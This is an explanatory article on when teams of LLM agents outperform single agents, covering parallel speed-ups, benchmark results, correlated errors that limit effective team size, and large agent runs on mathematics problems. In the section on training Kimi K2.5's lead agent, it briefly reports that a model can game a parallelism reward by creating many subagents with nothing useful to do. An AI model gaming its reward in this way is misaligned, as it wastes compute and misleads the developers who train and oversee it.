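The main benefit of a team is more total working memory. If 20 subagents each read 100,000 tokens of web pages and report back in 1,000 tokens, the team covers 2 million tokens but adds only 20,000 to the lead agent's context. A team can also finish sooner, try different approaches and check its own work. The benefit of trying different approaches is the least certain, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The effective team size, meaning the number of fully independent agents that would supply as much information,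 can therefore be much smaller than the actual number of agents.

Dividing the work also causes problems. A subagent has only the lead agent's instructions to work from. When Anthropic's lead agent gave its subagents a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Early versions of the system also created 50 subagents for simple questions, and agents distracted each other with updates. A subagent's mistake can end up in the final answer if nobody checks its work.

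Messages between agents also take compute. If ten agents each send a 1,000-token report to the other nine, the team has to read 90,000 tokens. With 100 agents, it would have to read 9.9 million. Having the agents report only to a lead agent avoids most of this reading, but the team's result then depends on what the lead agent picks out of the reports.

### How much faster a team can be

Amdahl's law, a standard result in parallel computing, gives the most that $n$ workers can speed up a job if a share $p$ of the work can run in parallel:

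$$S(n) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 minutes and 90% of it can run in parallel. Ten agents need 10 minutes for the sequential part and 9 for the rest, which makes them 5.3 times faster. A hundred agents need 10.9 minutes, so they are about nine times faster. No number of agents can finish in less than 10 minutes, so the speed-up can't exceed tenfold. Amdahl's law, which gives these figures, overestimates the speed-up because it leaves out the time agents spend on messages and assumes that they can share the parallel work evenly.

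Uneven shares matter a lot in practice, since a lead agent often has to wait for its slowest subagent. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, therefore counts "critical steps":

$$K = \sum_t \left( m_t + \max_i s_{i,t} \right)$$

At each stage $t$, the lead agent takes $m_t$ steps and subagent $i$ takes $s_{i,t}$. The number of critical steps, $K$, is the sum over all stages of the lead agent's steps and the slowest subagent's steps. Suppose the lead agent uses one step to assign work to three subagents, which need 20, 25 and 60 steps. The stage takes 106 steps in total, of which 61 are critical. Splitting the longest job evenly between two subagents would reduce the critical steps to 31, but splitting either of the other jobs would save no time.

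Kimi K2.5 can run up to 100 subagents, and its swarm finished broad search tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. If all 100 were working, Amdahl's law implies that about 79% of the work ran in parallel. With the other 21% running in sequence, tripling the team would raise the speed-up only to 4.6. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* reports the same factor of 4.5 for the current version, which can run 300 subagents. The close match with the prediction may be a coincidence, because typical runs may use far fewer subagents than the maximum.

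Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions by running three to five subagents at once, each using at least three tools in parallel. If that meant 15 searches at a time, a 90% cut would require that 96% of the original time went to work that could be done in parallel. This is plausible for web research, where a single agent spends much of its time waiting for one search after another.

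### When one agent can see everything

Speed is a separate matter from quality, and there is a theoretical reason to expect one agent to give better answers. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base it on a theorem from information theory. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ the full context, and $M$ the messages that agents write from that context. Then

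$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context they came from. An agent with the full context could always write the same messages to itself and answer from those, so in principle it can do at least as well as the team.

The theorem is correct but has limited application to real agents, because it assumes that one agent can hold the whole context and use it perfectly. For the board-member question, the context would include a large number of web pages, many of which the single agent never reached. The theorem also does not account for the work of reasoning. A real model may find an answer more easily in a good summary than in a long, messy original, even though the original contains more information.

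Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. They used Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models without any tools, and gave the single agent and each team the same total limit on reasoning tokens. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent was right 41.8% of the time on average, and the best kind of team, in which agents debated, was right 38.8% of the time. With 10,000 tokens, the gap almost disappeared (42.6% against 42.3%). Teams were clearly ahead only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

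A team and a single agent with the same token limit may not use the same number of tokens. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had a limit of 1,000 tokens, a team that worked in sequence produced about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent, but still did worse. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things, which sometimes led to an answer that the single agent had missed. More often, the team drifted from the question.

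The sequential team did beat the single agent when Tran and Kiela damaged the context by replacing 70% of its tokens with random ones. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30%, and also when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic. This suggests that a long context alone is a weak reason to use a team, at least while everything fits in the context window. But the questions were much shorter than real research tasks, and the models were older.

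### Which tasks gain from a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT studied tasks where agents use tools and have to respond to what they find. They tested 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five arrangements of agents and six benchmarks. There would have been 270, but Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the last two benchmarks.

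The arrangements were a single agent and four kinds of team. In independent teams, three agents worked alone and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had a lead agent that directed three subagents and checked their work. In decentralised teams, three agents debated for three rounds. Hybrid teams had a lead agent but also let subagents talk to each other. The table gives the single agent's average success rates and the relative change from those rates for the best and worst kinds of team.

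| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralised | +57%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralised |
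| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%, so using a team instead of a single agent brought no benefit on average. The result depended mostly on the type of task. In financial analysis, one subagent can study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, without waiting for each other. A single agent went through these in turn and tended to stop too early.

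PlanCraft tasks have no such parts. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two agents were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

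The worst results also reflect a simple design. Kim and colleagues gave the independent teams no voting and no verifier, to isolate the effect of working in parallel. The 70% fall on PlanCraft therefore doesn't predict how parallel attempts would perform with a reliable way to choose between them.

Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones, where the lead agent can catch a mistake before merging the results. These factors are estimates, based on the record of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63.0% of tasks against 53.4%), and centralised teams failed on 53.7%. The error factors did not help predict success after adjustment for other features of the teams.

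The comparison may also not have held compute equal. Kim and colleagues write that they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But they also report that single agents had about three times as many successes per token as centralised teams, although the two succeeded almost equally often (46.6% and 46.3%). That is possible only if the teams used about three times as many tokens. The stated limits also allowed teams more work, with 10 rounds for a single agent and up to 45 for the subagents of a centralised team. If the teams did use more compute, that may explain part of their gain in finance, and it would make their losses in planning look even worse.

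The study also produced a formula with 20 fitted constants that predicts success from the model, task and team. It explains 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to (a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373). A simpler formula, based on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%. The full formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks. It predicted that hybrid teams would do best with three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, but they did not with any of them.

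A second fit describes how the number of turns grows with the number of agents:

$$T = 2.72 \times (n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

For larger teams, doubling the number of agents more than triples the number of turns. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little room to reason. However, they fitted this relationship mostly to teams of that size, and their test of larger teams is less discouraging. Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to seven agents, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. A swarm whose subagents report only to a lead agent also avoids much of the communication that increases the number of turns.

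### Models too strong or too weak for a team

Teams stop being worthwhile, according to Kim and colleagues, once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. In their formula, the effect of adding agents (on a logarithmic scale) is

$$0.040 - 0.236\,z$$

where $z$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at $z = 0.17$, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%.

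Some such limit must exist, because a team can add little where one agent nearly always succeeds. The evidence for setting it at 45% is mixed. The rule held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But OpenAI's models succeeded on 46.5% of finance tasks working alone and 79% in centralised teams, and decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on Workbench, where single agents already succeeded on 62.9% of tasks. The −0.236 estimate is also no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.105$) once the analysis accounts for the tendency of results on the same benchmark to be similar.

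With only six benchmarks, it is hard to separate the effect of the single agent's success rate from the effect of the task's structure. Finance tasks were easy to divide and had a low single-agent success rate, while PlanCraft tasks were hard to divide and had a high one. Structure probably matters more, since teams still brought gains on finance tasks when the single agent's success rate was above 45%, and centralised teams did worse than single agents on Terminal-Bench, where that rate was well below 45%.

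A model can also be too weak to benefit from working in a team. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, July 2026) tested teams of different sizes on the 89 tasks of a version of Terminal-Bench. The agents worked in turn and passed on summaries. A team of three had one agent to solve the task, one to test the result and one to sum up. The team of five added one agent to explore the environment first and another to approve the result. The last column shows how many tokens the GPT-5-mini teams wrote, compared with one agent.

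| Agents | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | Tokens written (GPT-5-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 9.7% | 1 |
| 3 | 34.1% | 9.0% | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 34.8% | 10.5% | 2.4 times |
| 7 | 31.5% | 10.5% | 4.2 times |

Extra agents helped GPT-5-mini but barely helped the weaker GPT-5-nano, whose agents sent work back for correction more often without solving many more tasks. Sander and colleagues compared team sizes for only these two models, so the minimum ability a model needs to benefit from extra agents could lie anywhere between them. That minimum presumably also depends on the task. A team can divide a hard problem into easier ones, but some member still has to be able to solve each of them.

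The gain for GPT-5-mini is also less impressive than it looks, because total compute was not equal. Three separate runs of the single agent solved 38 of the 89 tasks (43%) at least once. With a good verifier, three attempts would therefore have beaten any of the teams, though they would have used somewhat more tokens than the team of five. Performance fell at seven agents because more runs hit the benchmark's time limit. The number rose from about 3 in 89 with one agent to 50 with seven, as one would expect when agents work one after another.

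If there is both a lower and an upper limit on difficulty, teams would help only with tasks in between. Better models would move that range towards harder tasks, so teams may become unnecessary for some jobs and useful for others that no agent could previously attempt.

### Training a model to delegate

Nearly all of these teams used models that followed written instructions on how to cooperate. Developers can instead train a model to lead a team. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey, found only one public industrial case in its collection, Kimi K2.5, that explicitly disclosed using reinforcement learning to train the lead agent.

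Moonshot AI trained only the lead agent and kept the subagents fixed. If it had trained both, a wrong answer would not have shown whether the lead agent had assigned the work badly or a subagent had done it badly. To save compute, training began with small subagents and moved to larger ones. The reward in *Kimi K2.5* has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

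The last part, $r_{\text{perf}}$, rewards a good final result. Training with it alone tended to produce a lead agent that did everything itself, a problem Moonshot AI calls serial collapse. To counter that, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating subagents, but a model can exploit it by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do. The third reward, $r_{\text{finish}}$, discourages this by rewarding completed subtasks. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are gradually reduced to zero during training, so that by the end only the final result is rewarded.

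Moonshot AI also chose training tasks that one agent could hardly finish within its step limit, such as searching many sources or downloading large numbers of files. As training went on, the model succeeded more often and ran more work in parallel. The limit applied to critical steps, which count only the longest-running subagent when several work in parallel, so a hundred subagents taking ten steps each used no more of the limit than one subagent taking ten. The lead agent therefore learned to save time but had little reason to save compute.

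Improving the subagents may matter more than improving the lead agent. Kim and colleagues combined strong and weak models in centralised teams on BrowseComp-Plus. In all three model families, teams with strong subagents and a weak lead agent scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher than teams with weak subagents and a strong lead agent. Those differences are small for 100 tasks, and none of the lead agents had Kimi's kind of training.

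### The same model with and without a team

Developers' own comparisons show larger gains than most academic ones but have fewer controls. The table lists them alongside results for the newest models that Kim and colleagues tested. The Kimi scores come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* model card.

| Model and test | One agent | Team | Was total compute equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's research tasks | Not published | 90.2% better | No |
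| Kimi K2.5, BrowseComp (web research) | 60.6%, or 74.9% with context management | 78.4% | No |
| Kimi K2.5, WideSearch (broad searches) | 72.7% | 79.0% | No |
| GPT-5.2, BrowseComp-Plus | 45% | 48% | Matched in theory, doubtful in practice |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BrowseComp-Plus | 36% | 50% | Matched in theory, doubtful in practice |
| Gemini 3 Flash, BrowseComp-Plus | 34% | 48% | Matched in theory, doubtful in practice |

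Anthropic's team of agents used Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Sonnet 4 for the subagents. In ordinary use, Anthropic's single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with four times as many tokens.

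Kimi K2.5's swarm scored 17.8 points higher on BrowseComp than a plain single agent. But a single agent that discarded old material when its context filled up scored 14.3 points higher than the plain one, so the swarm beat it by only 3.5 points. The WideSearch comparison may also overstate the benefit of the swarm. According to test notes reproduced by DeepInfra, Moonshot AI used no context management outside BrowseComp and counted any task that outgrew the context as a failure. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* points out that Moonshot AI also did not disclose how much processing and memory the subagents used.

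Upgrading the model can improve results as much as using a team of agents. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, less than three months after K2.5, and it scored 83.2% on BrowseComp, The Decoder reported. That is 4.8 points above K2.5's swarm, a bigger gain than the 3.5 points the swarm added. Anthropic likewise found a larger performance gain from upgrading Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 than from doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

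On some tasks, teams can make up for differences between models. GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini models had equal scores on a general index of ability, but working alone they scored between 34% and 45% on BrowseComp-Plus. With the best kind of team for each, all three scored between 48% and 50%. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results inflates the team scores somewhat, and GPT-5.2's gain of 3 points could easily be chance on 100 tasks. The Gemini models' gains of 14 points are harder to attribute to chance or selection.

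On command-line tasks, extra agents did not come close to making up for a weaker model. The best GPT-5-mini team that Sander and colleagues tested, a team of five, solved 34.8% of the tasks. The same team solved 71.5% with GPT-5.3-Codex, a much stronger model, but that score was only in the middle of the public ranking of agents built on GPT-5.3-Codex.

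## Why each added agent contributes less

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If one agent misreads a question, another will probably misread it too, and its vote then adds confidence without adding information. When every agent answers the same question and the majority decides, most of the possible benefit comes from the first few agents. Teams that divide a job, use outside tools or can check their answers are less limited in this way.

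### Counting independent agents

Pollsters face a similar problem. Ten members of one family tell them less about a country than ten strangers do, and in 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish published a standard correction for this. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply it to agents. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two agents' results. It is 0 if one agent's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if the two are always right and wrong together. If each agent is right with probability $p$, the share of right answers in a team of $N$ has the variance

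$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

For independent agents, $\rho = 0$ and the bracket equals 1. The effective team size is the number of independent agents that would give the same variance:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

At $\rho = 0.3$, 10 agents count as 2.7 independent opinions and 1,000 count as 3.3. The effective size can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is about 3.3 here, so the last 990 agents add less than one.

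Agents don't have to communicate for $\rho$ to be high. In a follow-up, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, explain that when copies of a model answer separately, the correlation comes from differences between questions:

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's chance of answering question $k$ correctly and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all questions. Suppose half of a set of yes-or-no questions are easy and half are hard, and the model has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 10% chance for each hard one. Then $\rho = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64$, and any number of copies counts as at most 1.6 agents. A vote among a thousand copies would be right on nearly all the easy questions and wrong on nearly all the hard ones, so it would score 50%, the same as one copy.

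Measured correlations are often this high or higher. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and knowledge questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a separate test in which 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies of a model took part in a prediction market. Every team counted as 1.4 to 1.5 agents, as the formula predicts, and none was clearly more accurate than a single agent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that even models from different companies made very similar errors.

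| Agents | Correlation $\rho$ | Most they can count as, $1/\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one open model, average of 13 models | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| Copies of one model in a prediction market | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Different small models in a prediction market | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3.3 to 10 |

Better models may make this worse. When two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this happens more often when both models are accurate overall.

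### Earlier claims for large teams

An early paper, *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024), reported that accuracy kept rising as a model produced more answers and the final one was chosen by vote. Other researchers soon found that more calls to the model could also lower accuracy. Voting helps only on questions where the model's most common answer is right, so accuracy on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions can rise and then fall.

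A 2025 study tested much larger teams. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the researchers arranged more than a thousand agents in networks where messages travel in only one direction, and performance followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The fitted curve therefore also has a ceiling, although the study is sometimes cited in favour of very large teams.

### Three regimes

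Bertalanič and Fortuna's main contribution is to let the correlation change with the size of the team:

$$\rho_N = cN^{-\beta}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+c(N-1)N^{-\beta}}$$

The constant $c$ sets the level of correlation, and $\beta$ sets how fast it falls as the team grows. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the Chinchilla formula.) If $\beta = 0$, the team's effective size has a hard ceiling of $1/c$. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team, roughly as $N^{\beta}/c$. If $\beta$ is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the team. The table shows how much $\beta$ matters when $c = 0.3$.

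| $\beta$ | Regime | 10 agents count as | 1,000 agents count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hard ceiling | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | Sublinear | 4.0 | 18 |
| 0.5 | Sublinear | 5.4 | 95 |
| 1 | Linear | 7.9 | 769 |

Copies of one model should hit a hard ceiling, because adding a copy doesn't make the existing ones differ more. Discussion lowers the ceiling further. Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that each round removes a fixed share of the remaining disagreement. If agents start at $\rho = 0.5$ and each round removes 20%, two rounds raise $\rho$ to 0.68 and cut the ceiling from 2 agents to 1.5. Their model also predicts that the loss of diversity depends only on the number of other agents each agent reads multiplied by the number of rounds. Tests roughly confirmed this, so having each agent read fewer others mainly delays the loss.

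They fitted the law to 44 combinations of model, task and way of working, with teams of up to 30. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU-Hard (difficult four-choice questions), GSM-Hard (word problems with large numbers) and GPQA Diamond. The median $R^2$ was 0.999, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they fitted the ratio $N_{\text{eff}}/N$, which has to fall from about 1 to about 1/30 whenever the effective size barely grows. Forecasts are a better test. Curves fitted to teams of two, three and five predicted the effective size of larger teams with average errors of 6% to 12% for three model families, and 27% for teams that mixed them.

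Every debating team had a hard ceiling. On MMLU-Hard, 30 debating copies of Qwen2.5-7B produced as much variety in their answers as 1.12 independent agents would. On GSM-Hard, agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's reached the sublinear regime, and 30 of them were equivalent to about 6 independent agents. But this measure includes variety in wrong answers as well as right ones, and a word problem has many possible wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether each agent was right, the same kind of team had a hard ceiling of about 1.4 independent agents. None of the 44 combinations reached the linear regime.

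The measure can also give a good team a low score, since agents that all give the right answer count as one. Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode answered 87% of the MMLU-Hard questions correctly on its own. Five debating copies of it counted as 1.02 agents, partly because they had little left to disagree about.

### What debate adds

Bertalanič and Fortuna gave agents the same instructions to revise under three conditions, to separate the effect of other agents' ideas from that of a second try. In a debate, each agent received other agents' answers. In self-correction, it received its own earlier answer, presented as another agent's. In the placebo condition, it received answers to unrelated questions.

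| Questions (Qwen2.5-7B) | One agent, first answer | 30 agents, self-correction | 30 agents, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 55.5% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM-Hard | 10.0% | 28.2% | 26.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.3% | 31.3% | 31.8% |

Debate produced a large gain on GSM-Hard, but self-correction produced a slightly larger one. The placebo also gave almost the same effective team size as self-correction on those problems. The benefit therefore came from reconsidering the question, and the other agents' answers added nothing measurable. Because each agent had to read 29 messages, debate also used about 46 times as many input tokens per effective agent as self-correction.

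The size of the gain from a second try probably depends on the prompt, which unusually told agents to give the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Revision was therefore their first chance to reason before answering. The follow-up used the same order, and its results support this explanation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, revision added 26.5 points with one colleague and 26.6 with 29. Two models that reasoned first regardless of the prompt gained only 3 and 7 points on average across the five question sets. Debate might do better when agents have thought carefully and have real arguments to exchange, but these experiments don't test that.

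Agents learned from one another, but they also adopted one another's mistakes. In teams of ten on MMLU-Hard, an agent with a wrong answer switched to a correct majority 89% of the time, but an agent with a right answer switched to a wrong majority 60% of the time. On GPQA Diamond, 30 debating agents agreed unanimously on 76% of the questions and were unanimously wrong on 48% of all questions. Nearly two-thirds of their unanimous answers were therefore wrong, so agreement was not a sign of reliability.

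### Mixing models

If correlation is the problem, adding different models should help more than adding copies of the same one. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, February 2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. Sixteen identical agents scored 65.3% by voting and 65.5% by debating. Two agents with different models and different instructions scored 67.7% by voting and 67.9% by debating, and larger mixed teams reached about 77%. Teams that varied only the models needed four agents to beat the sixteen identical ones, while teams that varied only the instructions needed eight or twelve.

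The result for two agents is weaker evidence for diversity than it appears. The score for identical agents is an average over the three models, including the weakest, so a mixed team can beat it without beating sixteen copies of the best model. Also, when two agents vote and a coin toss settles ties, the pair is exactly as accurate as its average member, however different the two are. The pair's advantage in voting therefore probably came from which models and instructions it contained, or from how ties were settled. The gains of the larger mixed teams are better evidence that diversity helps.

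Teams look weaker when compared with their best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for the best team of five among eight models and tested it on separate questions. It scored 83.2%, 22 points above its average member but below its strongest member's 86.8%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result with 15 models. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

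Combining different models works better when they are similar in quality. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that combining three answers from models of similar quality was about 2.7 points more accurate on average than combining three answers from the best single model. When Chen combined models regardless of quality, majority votes among three models scored 10 points below the best of the three on a hard benchmark, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one.

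Mixing different models also helps with numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models for order-of-magnitude guesses about quantities in physics, geography and demographics. Copies of one model tended to miss in the same direction by similar amounts, and this shared bias made up about 87% of their squared error. Averaging more copies doesn't remove it. Five small models from different developers had partly different biases, and their average was more accurate than the best of the five.

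Diversity still raises the ceiling without removing it. For a very large team drawn equally from $G$ model families,

$$N_{\text{eff}} \to \frac{1}{\dfrac{\rho_{\text{same}}}{G} + \rho_{\text{different}}\left(1-\dfrac{1}{G}\right)}$$

In the prediction-market experiment, correlations were 0.70 within a family and 0.40 between families. At those values, four families count as at most 2.1 independent agents, and an unlimited number of families as at most 2.5. Bertalanič and Fortuna keep $\beta$ at zero in their fits for mixed teams, although they describe those teams as escaping the hard ceiling. On MMLU-Hard, thirty agents from three families counted as 1.34 agents, compared with 1.12 for copies of one model.

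*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* traces most of the correlation to the training stage that adjusts a model towards answers people prefer. If that is right, developers could also lower it by training models that differ more. Making a model's output more random does not seem to be enough. When Fortuna and Bertalanič tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, the answers became less correlated, but the extra variety consisted of wrong answers and the majority vote was no more accurate.

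### When more agents make things worse

The formula for effective team size can predict a plateau but not a decline. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (June 2026) found that accuracy can decline as a team grows. They tested one to eight agents working in sequence. Each agent read the whole conversation and added to it, and after three rounds the first agent wrote the final answer. With models of 7 billion or 8 billion parameters, accuracy generally fell as agents were added. With models of 70 billion or 72 billion, it often rose at first and then fell. On logical reasoning, Llama-3.1-70B scored 27 points lower with eight agents than with one.

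A longer conversation is harder to read, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with filler text that made every conversation equally long. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on abstract algebra still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. They conclude that coordination itself lowers accuracy, for example when one agent's wrong step misleads the agents after it. That is plausible, but the test had only 17 questions per subject, each run three times. The fall from 73% to 65% is only four answers out of 51, which makes it weaker evidence than the 27-point loss.

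Accuracy fell less when agents revised their answers in parallel. In the follow-up by Fortuna and Bertalanič, going from five debating agents to 30 lowered accuracy by at most 3 points in six of 13 models and raised it in three. A vote can still be right when a few agents answer badly, whereas a team that works in sequence depends on every step.

### Which teams the formula leaves out

Most of these experiments used small models that answered the same short question without tools, often without reasoning first. Reasoning alone changes the result somewhat. The two models in the follow-up that reasoned before answering had a lower average correlation (0.66 against 0.81). Going from one agent to 30 raised their voting accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points, while accuracy for the other 11 models changed by a point or less. The forecasting and legal tests show that shared errors also affect larger models,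 but nobody has measured $\rho$ for a team of frontier agents on a week-long project.

With a reliable verifier, agents don't need to vote, so the ceiling of $1/\rho$ no longer applies. With a perfect verifier, ten copies of the model that has a 90% chance on easy questions and a 10% chance on hard ones would solve nearly all the easy questions and 65% of the hard ones. That is about 83% overall, while a vote would stay near 50%. The follow-up found the same gap between coverage and voting that Brown and colleagues had measured. On GSM8K, coverage rose from 34% with one agent to 54% with 30, but going from two voters to 30 raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 points.

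Verification does not help with questions that every agent gets wrong. Chen found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical estimate based on the correlation between pairs of models was 2.1%, so pairwise correlation can underestimate how often every agent in a large team fails together. On multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right, perhaps partly by guessing. When Chen removed the options from 79 of those questions, all the models failed on the same ten.

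Outside tools can lower $\rho$, because a search result or program output gives the model information it did not have. Bertalanič and Fortuna expect tools to raise the ceiling but did not test any. The benefit also depends on agents using the tools differently, since thirty copies that run the same search and read the same inaccurate page will still make the same mistake.

The formula fits least well when agents divide the work, because they no longer answer the same question. Twenty agents that each write one part of a program produce twenty parts, however similar their errors are. Correlated errors can even help if every part has to work. If each part has a 95% chance of being right, twenty independent parts are all right only 36% of the time, but if they always succeed or fail together, they are all right 95% of the time. But correlated errors do harm when agents review each other's work,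 because a reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the agent that made them.

Experiments that divide software work among agents show gains well beyond a handful of agents. In *Agensh* (2026), teams had six hours to reproduce existing programs and were scored on the share of tests their versions passed. One agent passed 19.3% on average, 8 agents 20.7%, 32 agents 26.5% and 128 agents 28.8%. These gains would be unexpected if the effective team size were only one or two. But the largest team also had up to 128 times as much agent time as the single agent, and going from 32 agents to 128 added only 2.3 percentage points.

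Returns also diminished in a second coding experiment. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a strong lead agent improved on a single agent by 3.2% with two cheaper workers and by 7.1% with sixteen. Workers rarely edited the same file, so conflicting edits do not fully explain the diminishing returns. Reports from agents that checked the work became less useful as the team grew, and letting agents message one another did not improve the results.

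## What runs with thousands of agents show

The largest team in the *Agensh* coding experiments had 128 agents. In September 2026, OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on one famous mathematics problem and solved it in less than four days. The run shows that a very large team can produce an important result, but it does not show whether fewer agents would have been enough. For AI research itself, the best public data come from OpenAI's staff, whose use of agents has grown much faster than the number of experiments they run.

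### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether these equations allow a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The answer is yes. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit, although its energy stays finite and the outside force on it stays smooth.

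OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so they set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Its agents worked in groups and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Staff gave the groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so that some tried to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth while others looked for a counterexample.

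One of the supposedly easier problems asked the same question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Partway through, it also switched them to a version of the model that had been trained further. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, including to the group that found the proof. That group finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in the formal language Lean and verify it.

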